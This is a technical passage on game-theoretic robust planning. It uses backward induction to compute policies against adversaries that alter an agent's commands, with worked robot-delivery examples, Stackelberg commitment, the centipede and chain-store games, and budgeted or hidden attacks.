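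Venkatesh and colleagues needed many attackers because theirs had learned by trial and error, and a policy that does well against one such attacker may do badly against another. McMahan and colleagues computed the best attack exactly, so further attackers would have added nothing to their result. Testing several hundred maps with randomly placed lava and unmonitored regions would have been useful, because the gap between the ordinary and robust scores would have shown how much safety usually lowers the score in such grids.

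## Why does solving the last stage first give a policy that is right at every state?

A short proof by induction covers every attacker that stays within the feasible set, so designers don't have to test a rollback policy against attackers one by one. The proof applies from every state and stage, including those the victim never expects to see.

### The proof by induction

Take again an attacker that sees each command and can replace it, and that wants only the victim's loss. For every stage h and state s, the proof has to establish two things about the number Vₕ(s) in the rollback table:

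- A victim that follows the rollback policy from stage h on gets at least Vₕ(s) on average, whatever the attacker does.
- An attacker that uses the replies recorded in the table holds the victim to at most Vₕ(s) on average, whatever the victim does.

If both are true, Vₕ(s) is the minimax value from s onward, and the rollback policy achieves it.

After stage H there is nothing left to earn, so both statements hold with a value of zero. Now suppose they hold at every state of stage h + 1, and the victim is in state s at stage h.

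The victim sends the rollback command a, and the attacker turns it into some b in B(s, a). The victim collects r(s, b) and moves to a state s′, from which it gets at least Vₕ₊₁(s′) by assumption. Averaged over the possible s′, its total is at least qₕ(s, b). By definition, Vₕ(s) is the smallest qₕ(s, b) that the attacker can bring about when the victim sends a, so the victim gets at least Vₕ(s).

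The attacker can hold the victim's total to at most Vₕ(s), whatever command the victim sends. It answers with the recorded reply, which makes qₕ(s, b) as small as possible for that command, and from the next stage on it can hold the victim to Vₕ₊₁(s′). The victim's total is then at most the smallest value of qₕ(s, b) for the command it sent, and Vₕ(s) is the largest of these smallest values.

Both statements now hold at stage h, and repeating the same step proves them for every earlier stage, back to stage 1. The argument for the victim's side does not depend on how the attacker picks b, so the victim gets at least Vₕ(s) even if the attacker remembers the whole game or acts at random.

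The step needs correct values at every s′, including states the victim will avoid. In the delivery game, the robot rejects "short" because Bridge is worth only 2. If the designers had not calculated Bridge's value because they assumed a sensible robot would not go straight there, they could not have checked that assumption.

### The one-shot deviation principle

Game theorists use the *one-shot deviation principle* to test whether policies are subgame-perfect. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, calls a player's policy unimprovable if the player can never gain by changing its action at a single point and keeping to the policy everywhere else. If every player's policy is unimprovable given the others', the policies are subgame-perfect, so it is enough to check changes at one point at a time.

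The proof undoes a supposed improvement one stage at a time. If a new plan that differs from the old one at several stages does better from some state, we can restore the old actions at the last stage where the two plans differ. This cannot lower the score, because from that stage on the plans differ in only one action, and changing a single action of the old plan never raises the score. We then repeat this at each earlier stage where the plans differ, until the old plan is fully restored. The score has never gone down, so the new plan cannot have been better.

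Rollback builds policies that pass this test because, at each state, it holds later play fixed and chooses the attacker's best reply to each command and the victim's best command given those replies. The principle also makes it much easier to check a policy from another source. The table in the grid experiment has 2,000 entries with five possible commands each, so checking it against a given attacker requires trying at most 8,000 single changes, instead of comparing up to 5²⁰⁰⁰ complete policies.

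For games that never end, the principle also needs what Manea calls continuity at infinity, meaning that what happens in the distant future must hardly affect the total reward. Discounting ensures this if the rewards are bounded. Without this condition, the principle can fail. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it keeps moving for ever and 0 if it ever stops. The policy "always stop" earns 0, and changing one action only delays the stop, so no single change improves the policy, even though never stopping would earn 1.

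### Subgame-perfect play and guaranteed reward

Rollback also works when the attacker has its own reward function. The designers then keep two values for each state, one for each side, and the side to move picks the action that is best for itself. The result is subgame-perfect in any finite turn-based game where both sides see the state. Battigalli (2026) adds in *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* that it is the only subgame-perfect solution if there are no chance events and the player whose move decides between two outcomes is never indifferent between them. If there are ties, there may be several subgame-perfect solutions.

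A subgame-perfect policy doesn't always give the victim its best guarantee. In one of Battigalli's examples, two firms, Ann's and Bob's, each choose high or low output, and Ann moves first. If Ann chooses high, Bob gets 1 from low output and 0 from high, so rollback predicts that Bob will choose low, which gives Ann 3. Ann should therefore choose high. But if Bob chooses high anyway, Ann gets 0, whereas low output would have guaranteed her at least 1. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) says that an equilibrium strategy in a game that is not zero-sum "provides no performance guarantee".

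In a zero-sum game, Bob's best reply is also the worst one for Ann. Finding subgame-perfect policies and finding the best guarantee therefore require the same comparisons, so one rollback calculation gives both.

The argument so far has used these conditions:

- Both sides see the current state and move one at a time. The victim can then have a separate entry for each state, and the attacker's minimum can come after the victim's command.
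- Each side's options, the transition probabilities and the rewards depend only on the current state and stage, together with any command just sent. Otherwise the single number Vₕ₊₁(s′) could not stand for everything that might follow s′. The victim must also care about its average total reward. A robot that needed a score of at least 5 would have to include its score so far in the state.
- The game has a last stage, and each side has finitely many options at each move. The induction starts from the last stage, and every maximum and minimum has to exist.
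- The attacker's gain is exactly the victim's loss. Subgame perfection does not need this condition, but the claim that the subgame-perfect solution is also the best guarantee does.

If the designers use the zero-sum formula against an attacker with other aims, the victim still gets at least Vₕ(s), though planning for the attacker's actual aims might have gotten it more.

### A third place in the delivery game

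A policy can have the best possible guarantee from the starting state and still contain bad decisions. Suppose the attacker in the delivery game can also alter "long" by sending the robot to a third place, Depot. There the attacker cannot interfere, and the robot can choose between a reward of 9 and a reward of 7. Elsewhere the robot follows the robust policy, going back at Bridge and walking at Road.

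| Attacker's reply to "long" | Robot would take 9 at Depot | Robot would take 7 at Depot |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Detour | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Depot | 9 | 7 |

The lowest number in each column is 3.5, so both policies guarantee 3.5. An attacker that wants to do harm chooses the detour against either policy, so the robot never reaches Depot. The robot's choice at Depot could affect the guarantee only if it gave the robot less than 3.5, because the attacker would then have a reason to send the robot there.

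Each policy also forms an equilibrium with the attacker's most harmful replies, since neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) notes that even a zero-sum equilibrium can prescribe irrational play at points that have no chance of occurring. Subgame perfection rules this out. Rollback solves Depot separately and takes 9, so the robot gets the full benefit if a careless attacker sends it there. The same holds if an operator takes over for a stage and leaves the robot somewhere unexpected.

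In their proof, McMahan and colleagues argue that if the victim's choice at one stage is optimal, its later choices must be optimal at every state it can reach with non-zero probability, since otherwise it could gain by improving them. This is true if the attacker makes its most harmful reply, but not for every state to which some attacker might send the victim. In the example, the robot that takes 7 at Depot still has an optimal guarantee from the start. Their algorithm is unaffected because it solves every state, whether or not play is likely to reach it.

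Rollback exploits an attacker's mistake after it happens, but it doesn't favour moves that make one more likely. Suppose the robot could also end the game at the start for a guaranteed 3.5. Rollback would value this the same as "long" and could pick either, even though only "long" gives the attacker a chance to make a mistake. If the attacker sent the robot to Depot by mistake one time in a hundred and otherwise chose the detour, "long" would be worth 0.99 × 3.5 + 0.01 × 9 = 3.555.

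Stricter definitions of equilibrium can break such ties by assuming that players make mistakes with a small probability that shrinks to zero. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) compares several of these definitions. The closest to the robot's problem is one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which only the opponent makes mistakes. Polynomial-time methods exist for all the definitions the paper compares when the game is two-player, zero-sum and written out as a tree.

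### The centipede game

The best-known objection to rollback concerns what a player should conclude from a move that rollback rules out. It usually starts from the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced. Two players take turns and can each stop the game or pass. These are the payoffs for four moves in the version that Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses:

| Game ends when | Ann gets | Bob gets |
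|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

At move 4, Bob stops to get 6 instead of 5. Ann therefore stops at move 3 to get 4 instead of 3. Bob then stops at move 2 to get 4 instead of 3, and Ann stops at move 1 to get 2 instead of 1. Ann ends up with 2 and Bob with 1, although they would have had 6 and 5 if they had both kept passing.

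Now suppose that Ann passes at move 1. Under rollback, Bob should stop at move 2, because Ann would stop at move 3. But by the same reasoning, Ann would have stopped at move 1, so Bob may reasonably wonder whether she will pass again. If he passes at move 2 and plans to stop at move 4, he gets 3 if Ann stops at move 3 and 6 if she passes. On average, this is better than the 4 he gets by stopping at move 2 if the chance that Ann passes is above 1/3. If Ann foresaw that Bob might think this way, passing at move 1 may have been sensible.

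Binmore questioned rollback on these grounds in 1987, arguing that rational players might not keep to their rollback strategies after a deviation. The debate that followed centred on *common knowledge of rationality*, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* describes two criticisms. Reny and Bicchieri argued that the assumption undermines itself. If Bob knows enough about Ann's reasoning to be sure that she would stop at move 1, he must give up some of that knowledge once she has passed.

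Stalnaker argued instead that the assumption is coherent but doesn't lead to rollback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a game by Halpern, in which Ann and Bob each get 3 if they follow rollback and stay in until the end. But Ann can leave at once without either player being irrational. She leaves because she knows that if she stayed in, Bob would become unsure about her next move, and it would then be reasonable for him to leave.

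Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that common knowledge of rationality does lead to the rollback outcome. The two results are compatible because their assumptions differ. Aumann judges every choice by what the players know at the start, even choices at points they know they will not reach, while Stalnaker lets their knowledge change when something surprising happens.

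Aumann later found a proof for the centipede game that requires rationality only at moves the players actually reach. Suppose it were common knowledge that play would reach move 3 and go no further. Bob would then know at move 2 that passing would give him a payoff of 3 and stopping would give him 4, so he would stop, and play would never reach move 3. The same argument rules out every move except the first as the last one reached. However, it relies on the payoffs of the centipede game, and Aumann says that this weaker kind of rationality does not lead to rollback in general. Binmore (1997), in *Rationality and backward induction*, objected to the formal arguments on both sides. He argued that what Ann's pass should mean to Bob depends on the context, which the formal models leave out.

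Defenders of rollback can treat each surprising move as a slip that will not happen again. Bob then assumes that everyone will be rational from now on, whatever has happened so far. This assumption is consistent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it becomes less intuitive when the slips are frequent or systematic. After Ann has passed five times in a longer game, Bob would have to be stubborn to expect her to stop next time. The objection seems right as a criticism of using rollback to predict an opponent.

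### Why the victim's guarantee survives the objection

In a zero-sum game, the victim's half of the induction proof holds for every b that the attacker can choose, so the victim's guarantee holds even if the attacker is irrational or the victim believes it is. A foolish reply can't lower the expected value of that guarantee, and may raise it. For example, when the careless attacker sends the robot to Depot, the guarantee rises from 3.5 to 9.

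Battigalli points out that a single planner who works backwards only has to predict their own later choices, which they are well placed to do, while players who use rollback against each other also have to predict what the others would think after a surprise. Battigalli suspects that rollback seems compelling because it resembles the single planner's calculation. A victim that wants only a guarantee is in the single planner's position, because its designers have fixed its later choices in a table and the calculation accounts for the attacker by taking the lowest value that could result.

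The centipede game is not zero-sum, since both players gain if both keep passing, but stopping is still the safest choice at every move. At move 1, Ann is sure of 2 if she stops and risks getting 1 if she passes. At move 2, Bob is sure of 4 if he stops and risks getting 3 if he passes. The dispute is over whether rational players would settle for the safe amount when they have some reason to hope for more.

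The objection still has some force against two other uses of the rollback table. One is to forecast attacks. A real attacker may not strike first where the recorded replies show, either through error or because its aims differ from those in the model, so designers who put their only camera there could miss the attack. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) notes that people do not often play subgame-perfect equilibria in practice.

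The other is to get as much as possible from a particular attacker. The table has one entry for Road at the second stage, however the robot got there, so the robot walks even if the attacker has just passed up a chance to do harm. If the robot takes this as a sign that the attacker will interfere at Road with probability below 2/7, it expects more from running. But the attacker may have left "long" alone to look careless. If it then attacks when the robot runs at Road, the robot gets 0.4 on average instead of the 3.5 it could have guaranteed.

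## What changes when the attacker has aims of its own?

A victim that knows what the attacker wants may be able to earn more than its minimax value in two ways. It can stop guarding against attacks that would bring the attacker nothing, and it can deter attacks by threatening to respond to them. Rollback handles the first well, but it only allows threats that the victim would later want to carry out, so the policy it finds can be much worse than the best one.

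### Two tables instead of one

Against an attacker with its own reward function, rollback keeps two values for each state and stage: Vₕ(s) for the victim and Wₕ(s) for the attacker. Let g(s, b) be the attacker's reward when command b takes effect in state s. For each command a that the victim could send, McMahan and colleagues first find the attacker's best responses:

BRₕ(s, a) = the commands b in B(s, a) with the largest g(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) · Wₕ₊₁(s′).

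The victim then chooses its command with only these replies in mind:

Vₕ(s) = max over a of ( min over b in BRₕ(s, a) of [ r(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) ] ).

The attacker's expected total under the chosen command and reply goes into Wₕ(s). If g = −r, the formula reduces to the zero-sum one.

Suppose the attacker in the delivery game is a spy who wants to photograph the parcel and can do so only at Bridge. The spy gains 1 from a photograph and loses 0.1 for each command it alters, because someone might notice. Altering a command at the second stage would gain it nothing, so it doesn't interfere there. The robot can then earn 10 with "go" at Bridge and 8 with "run" at Road. At the start, "short" leads to Bridge and is therefore worth 10. If the robot sends "long", the spy gets 0.2 on average by doing nothing and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 by forcing the detour, so it forces the detour. This leaves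 the robot with an average of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. The robot should therefore send "short" and then "go", for a reward of 10.

The zero-sum policy was to take the long way and then walk or go back. Against the spy, it earns only 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, because the robot protects itself from sabotage that the spy has no reason to carry out.

### Ties

If the spy lost nothing by altering a command, it would not care at the second stage whether "go" earned the robot 10 or −20. The designers then have to assume how it would choose. In a *weak Stackelberg* solution, an indifferent attacker picks the reply that is worst for the victim, so the robot has to treat the spy as a vandal at the second stage, and the robot's value is 3.5. In a *strong Stackelberg* solution, the attacker picks the reply that is best for the victim, and the value is 10.

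McMahan and colleagues use the weak rule, while much of the literature on computing commitments uses the strong one. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the side that commits can sometimes adjust its policy slightly so that the reply it wants becomes strictly the best one. It then gets almost the payoff that the strong rule assumes. The robot can't do this with the spy, because none of the robot's second-stage actions affect the spy's reward. A spy with even a slight grudge would turn the expected 10 into −20, so the weak rule is the safer choice here.

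### A threat that rollback cannot use

Rollback misses the best policy in the following small game. A robot carries a load past a thief, who can raid it by using a transmitter to redirect it to a side gate, or stay out. Even if the thief stays out, the robot slides to the gate by accident with probability 0.1, and the thief finds it there. At the gate, the robot can retaliate by spraying the whole load with dye, which makes the load worthless to everyone, or absorb the loss and save what it can.

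| Outcome | Victim gets | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gets past the gate | 5 | 1 |
| The robot is at the gate and absorbs the loss | 1 | 2 |
| The robot is at the gate and retaliates | 0 | 0 |

The 1 in the first row is what the thief earns by spending the day on something else.

Rollback starts at the gate, where the robot gets 1 from absorbing and 0 from retaliating, so it absorbs. The thief therefore expects 2 from a raid and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 from staying out. It raids, and the robot gets 1.

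Now suppose that the robot commits to a policy for the gate before the thief decides, and that the thief knows the policy.

| Policy at the gate | Thief expects from raiding | Thief expects from staying out | Robot expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always absorb | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Always retaliate | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Retaliate with probability 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 4.549 |

If the robot always retaliates, it gets 4.5, because the thief stays out and the robot gets past the gate nine times in ten. Retaliating just over half the time is slightly better, since the threat still deters the thief and the robot sometimes saves part of the load after an accident. As the probability of retaliation falls towards one half, the robot's reward approaches 4.55. At exactly one half, the thief is indifferent between raiding and staying out. The robot gets 4.55 under the strong rule, but under the weak rule the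 thief raids and the robot gets 0.5. The game therefore has no best randomised commitment under the weak rule, because the robot can always get closer to 4.55 by moving the probability closer to one half without reaching it.

The threat works because retaliation hurts both sides. In a zero-sum game, whatever the robot gave up at the gate would go to the attacker, so a promise to do worse there would encourage a raid. For this reason, as Conitzer notes, the best commitments in a two-player zero-sum game are the policies with the best guarantee. Deterrence also requires the attacker to move before the threatened response. In a one-stage game with only action attacks, the attacker moves after the victim, and rollback finds the best commitment.

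### Testing the polynomial-time theorem

According to a theorem by McMahan and colleagues, designers can compute an optimal defence against an attacker with any aims in polynomial time if the game has a last stage, the victim sees the true state, and either the rewards take finitely many values or the attacker cannot change them. As before, an optimal defence gives the victim the most after the attacker's best response to the whole policy.

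The raid game meets these conditions. It has two stages and three possible rewards, and the robot always knows where it is. The raid is an action attack at the first stage. Everywhere else, the feasible set contains only the command that the robot sent. Yet the recursion returns a policy worth 1, while always retaliating is worth 4.5 by the same definition, so the recursion does not always find an optimal defence in this sense.

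The proof wrongly assumes that an optimal policy must choose optimally at every later state it can reach. A robot committed to retaliating reaches the gate with probability 0.1, and retaliating is the worse choice there. If the robot switched to absorbing and the thief still stayed out, the robot would gain 0.1 on average. But the thief would start raiding, and the robot's reward would fall from 4.5 to 1. The proof keeps the attacker's earlier moves fixed, even though the definition lets the attacker respond to the change.

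The argument that the victim gains nothing by randomising also holds only within a single stage. The thief decides whether to raid in the first stage, before the robot randomly picks its second-stage command, so the probability of retaliation affects the thief's decision.

None of this affects the zero-sum case. For other attackers, the recursion gives only the best policy for a victim that cannot commit to one in advance. Such a victim will do whatever is best for it when it reaches the gate, and an attacker that knows this will ignore any threat to do otherwise. The right policy is then to absorb, which gives a value of 1.

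Even this answer depends on how the victim's own ties are broken, which the formulas don't specify. Suppose retaliating also left the robot with 1. Rollback could then select either action for the gate. If it selected "absorb", the thief would raid and the robot would get 1. If it selected "retaliate", the thief would stay out and the robot would get 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Designers who use the recursion should therefore record tied commands and compare their effects on earlier stages, rather than keep whichever the program found first.

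### Why the best commitment is hard to compute

Rollback stores one pair of values for the gate, 1 for the robot and 2 for the thief. A search for the best commitment has to keep every pair the robot could produce by choosing its probability of retaliation, from (0, 0) to (1, 2). The best pair depends on what the thief could get in another part of the game, which the calculation has not yet reached.

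*Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (Ling, Kolter and Fang, 2022) shows with an example that no shorter record is enough. The follower, who replies to the leader's commitment, can leave at once for a payoff of k or stay and let the leader choose between two outcomes. One outcome gives the leader 10 and the follower −1, and the other gives −1 and 1. The leader has to mix the two so that staying is worth at least k to the follower, which makes the leader's best expected payoff (9 − 11k)/2. This payoff is different for every k between −1 and 1, so a record that gave the right answer for all of them would have to contain the whole line between the two outcomes.

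Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, gives a polynomial-time method for finding the best commitment in two-player games that have no chance moves and form a tree, where each sequence of moves leads to its own position. The method works backward from the end of the game, carrying sets of payoff pairs to the start.

Chance moves make the problem NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Letchford first published this result with Vincent Conitzer in 2010. The proof starts from the knapsack problem: given items with values pᵢ and weights wᵢ, choose the most valuable selection whose total weight is at most W. It turns this problem into a game as follows:

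1. The follower decides whether to take part. Staying away costs it W and gives the leader nothing.
2. If it takes part, chance picks one of N demands with equal probability.
3. The follower can comply with demand i, which gives the leader N·pᵢ and costs the follower N·wᵢ. It can also refuse.
4. If it refuses, the leader either lets it off or fines it N·wᵢ. The leader gets 0 in both cases.

The follower complies only with demands that the leader has promised to back with a fine. On average, each of these demands earns the leader pᵢ and costs the follower wᵢ. If their total cost exceeds W, the follower stays away. The leader therefore has to solve the knapsack problem to find the best set of demands to back.

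For example, suppose that three demands are worth 6, 5 and 5 to the leader and cost the follower the same amounts, and that staying away costs the follower 10.5. The leader should back the two smaller demands, for a total of 10. Backing the largest demand and either of the others would cost the follower 11, so the follower would stay away. So whether a threat is worth making in one state depends on the threats in other states, which rollback never evaluates together.

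Such a game fits the attack model, with the follower as an attacker whose moves are changes to commands and the random choice of a demand as an ordinary transition. Letchford breaks the follower's ties in the leader's favour, while McMahan and colleagues break them against the victim. If the weights are whole numbers, adding 1 to each fine and ½ to the cost of staying away removes this difference, because the follower is then never indifferent where it matters. Unless P = NP, therefore, no polynomial-time method can find an optimal defence against every attacker with its own aims, so the trouble with the theorem goes beyond its particular recursion.

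The proof also shows why the victim's ties make the problem difficult. The leader loses nothing by imposing a fine, so even a leader that cannot commit in advance could carry out these threats. Choosing the best combination of tied commands can therefore be as hard as the knapsack problem.

*Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) lists this hardness result for turn-based trees with chance moves as a known result, but also gives an approximation method. For any margin ε, the method finds a commitment whose value is within ε of the best. Its running time is polynomial in 1/ε, the height and size of the tree, and the range of the leader's payoffs.

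They also show that the exact problem becomes easy to solve if the leader can send the follower recommendations during play and punish it for ignoring them. In one of their examples, recommendations raise the leader's payoff from 1 to 1.5. A robot probably could not advise a thief in this way, so the approximation looks more useful for defence.

Both results are for trees. A robot's table usually has one entry for each cell and stage, whatever route the robot took, so different sequences of moves lead to the same entry. Letchford proves that finding the best randomised commitment is NP-hard in games of this kind even without chance moves. (If the game never ends, even an ordinary general-sum equilibrium can be hard to find.)

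### Is a deployed policy a credible commitment?

The gain from commitment can be very large. In one of Letchford's examples, the leader gets 0.01 under subgame-perfect play and 0.99 if it can commit, and other payoffs can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Whether a real victim can get this gain depends on what the attacker believes.

According to Conitzer, a commitment must be absolute, and the other side must see it before moving. Announcing a plan is not enough if the player would later gain by abandoning it, because the other side will expect this. Bošanský and colleagues likewise write that a leader who commits to future responses needs some way to enforce its threats.

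A deployed policy can reasonably be treated as a commitment, because a program follows its instructions as written. Its designers may also have shipped thousands of identical copies, so an attacker can study one and use what it learns against the others. Ling and colleagues justify commitment by repeated interaction, because a leader that breaks its word will be hurt by the different reply it faces next time. Security agencies already use such commitments. Letchford lists systems that schedule checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, air marshals on international flights, and Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston. In each case, the agency commits to a random schedule on the assumption that attackers may be watching.

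The designers can still change the program even if it can't change itself. The robot's owner would rather save part of the load than see it ruined, and may install an override to do so. If the thief suspects an override, the threat is no longer credible. The owner is also tempted to use one when deterrence is working. Even when the thief stays out, the robot slides to the gate one day in ten, and a policy of always retaliating would then destroy the load after an accident.

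Patrol schedules have less of this problem. Anyone can watch a patrol on an ordinary day, but the thief learns how the robot behaves at the gate only once the robot is there. The success of the patrol systems is therefore weak evidence that threats of retaliation work when retaliating would also harm the defender. A deployed policy seems to be a credible commitment when attackers can observe it often and its owner has little reason to override it. The raid example meets neither condition unless the designers do something more.

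Designers can remove the option to absorb. If the load carries a dye pack that bursts whenever the robot enters the gate, and nobody can disarm it on site, "retaliate" is the only possible outcome. Ordinary rollback on this new game gives the robot 4.5, compared with 1 without the dye pack, so the device is worth buying at any price below 3.5 in the same units. Letchford also studies commitments that lower the committer's payoff or are possible only at certain points. For deterministic commitments in trees without chance moves, the problem remains solvable in polynomial time. Designers can run rollback once for each version of the robot they could build, but with n options to keep or remove there are 2ⁿ versions.

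### The chain-store paradox

In 1978, Selten examined whether repetition alone could make the threat credible. In his example, a chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces a possible competitor in each, one after another. If a competitor stays out, the store gets 5 and the competitor gets 1. If the competitor enters, the store can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which gives them 0 each. The store would like to fight the first few competitors so that the rest stay away.

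Rollback gives a different result. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the store would share the market and the competitor enters. That outcome is fixed, so a price war in the nineteenth town would deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter. Selten accepted the logic but found it unconvincing as advice, and said that in the store's place he would try deterrence.

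The raid game leads to the same puzzle if the robot meets a new thief on each of 20 days. Under rollback, the robot absorbs all 20 raids and earns 20 in total. If it always retaliates and every thief believes the threat, it expects to earn 90. If only the last five thieves believed the threat, and the first 15 raids left the robot with nothing, it would still expect to earn 22.5.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and independently Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed how a little doubt changes the result. If competitors think there is a small chance that the store always fights, even an ordinary store has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market once would reveal that it doesn't. If there are enough towns, competitors stay out until near the end. Thieves have better grounds for such doubt than Selten's competitors, since a robot may really be running a program that always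 retaliates. If word gets around, the next thief also learns from each accident at the gate what the robot does there.

### When the attacker's aims are unknown or misreported

Plans based on the attacker's aims can fail badly if the designers are wrong about those aims. A robot that always retaliates earns 4.5 from a thief who wants the load, but nothing from a vandal who wants the load ruined, since the vandal will send it to the gate. Under the zero-sum calculation, the robot absorbs, which guarantees 1 against either. If thieves always raid a robot that absorbs, and a fraction q of attackers raid even a robot that retaliates, retaliating earns more on average only if 4.5 × (1 − q) is more than 1, which requires q to be below 7/9. Designers might reasonably choose to retaliate if they can estimate q with some confidence, but they have no basis for the choice if they know nothing about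 q.

An attacker may also spread false information about its own rewards, a case McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024) study in *Inception*. In their example, neither side sees the other's choice before moving. The table gives the victim's true reward first and the attacker's second.

| | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Victim plays up | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Victim plays down | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

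A victim that knows these rewards expects the attacker to play left, so it plays down. It gets 1 and the attacker gets 0. The victim's 1 depends on the attacker playing left, but the attacker is indifferent between left and right once the victim plays down. If the attacker convinces the victim that it prefers right, the victim plays up and expects 1. But the attacker plays left, so the victim gets 0 and the attacker gets 5.

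The attacker can use rollback to find a profitable lie of this kind. McMahan and colleagues restrict the search to false rewards that make one move clearly best for the attacker in each state, so a victim who believes the report and assumes a rational opponent knows which move to expect. Working back from the last stage, the attacker considers each move it could pretend to prefer, works out how the victim would respond, and finds its own best real move against that response. The calculation takes polynomial time.

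In the delivery game, a vandal could tell such a lie by convincing the designers that it is only a spy. The robot would then take the short way and send "go" at Bridge, getting −20 instead of the expected 10. A thief could gain from the opposite lie, that no threat would stop it. If the designers believe this, they may let the robot absorb raids, and the thief gets 2 from each instead of the 0.9 it would have got by staying out.

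A victim can protect itself by ignoring the report and planning for every policy the attacker could follow. In the table above, it would play up or down with equal probability and get 0.5 on average whatever the attacker does, which is less than the 1 it could get from an honest attacker. McMahan and colleagues point out that the attacker still has an information advantage. It knows the victim's rewards, so it can work out the cautious policy and choose its best response. In the example, it plays left and gets 2.5, while the victim still gets 0.5.

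## What if the attack is hidden, simultaneous or limited by a budget?

Rollback needs a state that contains everything relevant to the rest of the game. If the attacker can make only a few changes, designers can add the number it has left to the state. If both sides move at once, each state becomes a small game, and the victim may have to randomise. False observations cause the most trouble, because the victim no longer knows which state it is in. This section assumes that the attacker's only aim is the victim's loss.

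### A limited number of changes

Suppose the attacker can change at most K commands in the whole game, perhaps because each use of the transmitter makes it easier to trace. The ordinary recursion still gives a valid guarantee, but it allows a change at every stage, so the guarantee may be lower than it needs to be. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, get the exact value by adding d, the number of changes left, to the state. Their adversary is an imaginary "nature" that alters transition probabilities and rewards. For an attacker that alters commands, the recursion becomes

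Vₕ(s, d) = max over a of min { qₕ(s, a, d), min over b in B(s, a) of qₕ(s, b, d − 1) },

where

qₕ(s, b, d) = r(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) · Vₕ₊₁(s′, d).

In the first term, the attacker leaves the command alone and keeps all d changes. In the second, it uses one. When d = 0, only the first term remains.

These are the values for the delivery game with Bridge and Road:

| Changes left | Bridge | Road | "Short" | "Long", left alone | "Long", changed | Value at the start |
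|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8.4 | not possible | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

An attacker with only one change does more harm by waiting than by forcing the detour. Forcing the detour would use up its change, and the robot could then safely "go" at Bridge or "run" at Road, for an average of 9. With two changes, the attacker can force the detour and still make a change afterwards, so the value falls to 3.5, as in the ordinary recursion. Further changes make no difference because the game has only two stages.

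With a budget of K changes, the table needs K + 1 entries for each original entry, so a budget of three would increase the grid experiment's table from 2,000 entries to 8,000. Mannor and colleagues also let small changes use up only a fraction of the budget. Designers then have to round the remaining budget to a finite list of values.

The robot's policy now depends on how many changes the attacker is assumed to have left, so a wrong budget is dangerous. Suppose the designers assume one change but the attacker has two. The attacker uses the first to force the detour. The robot then acts as if no changes remain and takes both of its risks at the second stage, and the second change brings its average down to −10. The robot would have had 3.5 if its designers had assumed no limit.

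Mannor and colleagues suggest a way to choose the budget when deviations happen independently. If each of 20 stages goes wrong with probability 0.05, their formula gives a budget of four deviations, which will be enough with probability at least 0.95. An exact calculation gives three. They tested the approach on a simulated shop that stocks up to 20 items over 100 days and sometimes faces a rush of 20 customers in one day. Planning for about the expected number of rushes did nearly as well as knowing how likely a rush was. Planning for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse. But these rushes came at random, and an attacker's changes are not independent. A designer who limits an attacker's budget needs some other reason for the limit, such as a counter in the radio that locks after three overrides.

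### When the victim cannot see the changes

The recursion also requires the victim to know d, so the victim has to notice each change after it happens. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot, who can see whether there has been a storm. The delivery robot may have no such signal, because it can reach either Bridge or Road whether or not the attacker forced the detour.

Suppose the attacker has one change and the robot cannot tell whether it has been used. If the robot takes the long way and then always walks or goes back, the attacker's best choice is to force the detour, and the robot gets 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 instead of 4.4. The robot recovers part of the loss if it sends "go" at Bridge with probability 1/21. It then gets about 4.19 whether the attacker uses its change at the first stage or saves it for the second. Randomising helps because the attacker must decide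 whether to force the detour before it sees the robot's second command.

Mannor and colleagues also study a version in which nature fixes every deviation before play starts and the victim never observes any of them. Nature is weaker here because it cannot react to the states the victim reaches, but the victim's problem becomes NP-hard in general. If only the rewards can deviate, the problem remains solvable in polynomial time. Deviations in different states draw on the same budget, and nature can no longer choose them one at a time as play unfolds, so the planner has to consider them together.

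The victim may again want to randomise. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) gives an example where tossing a coin between two actions guarantees an average of 1/2, while every fixed choice guarantees 0. The paper also proves that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with two stages and a single reward that can change.

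### Rectangular uncertainty

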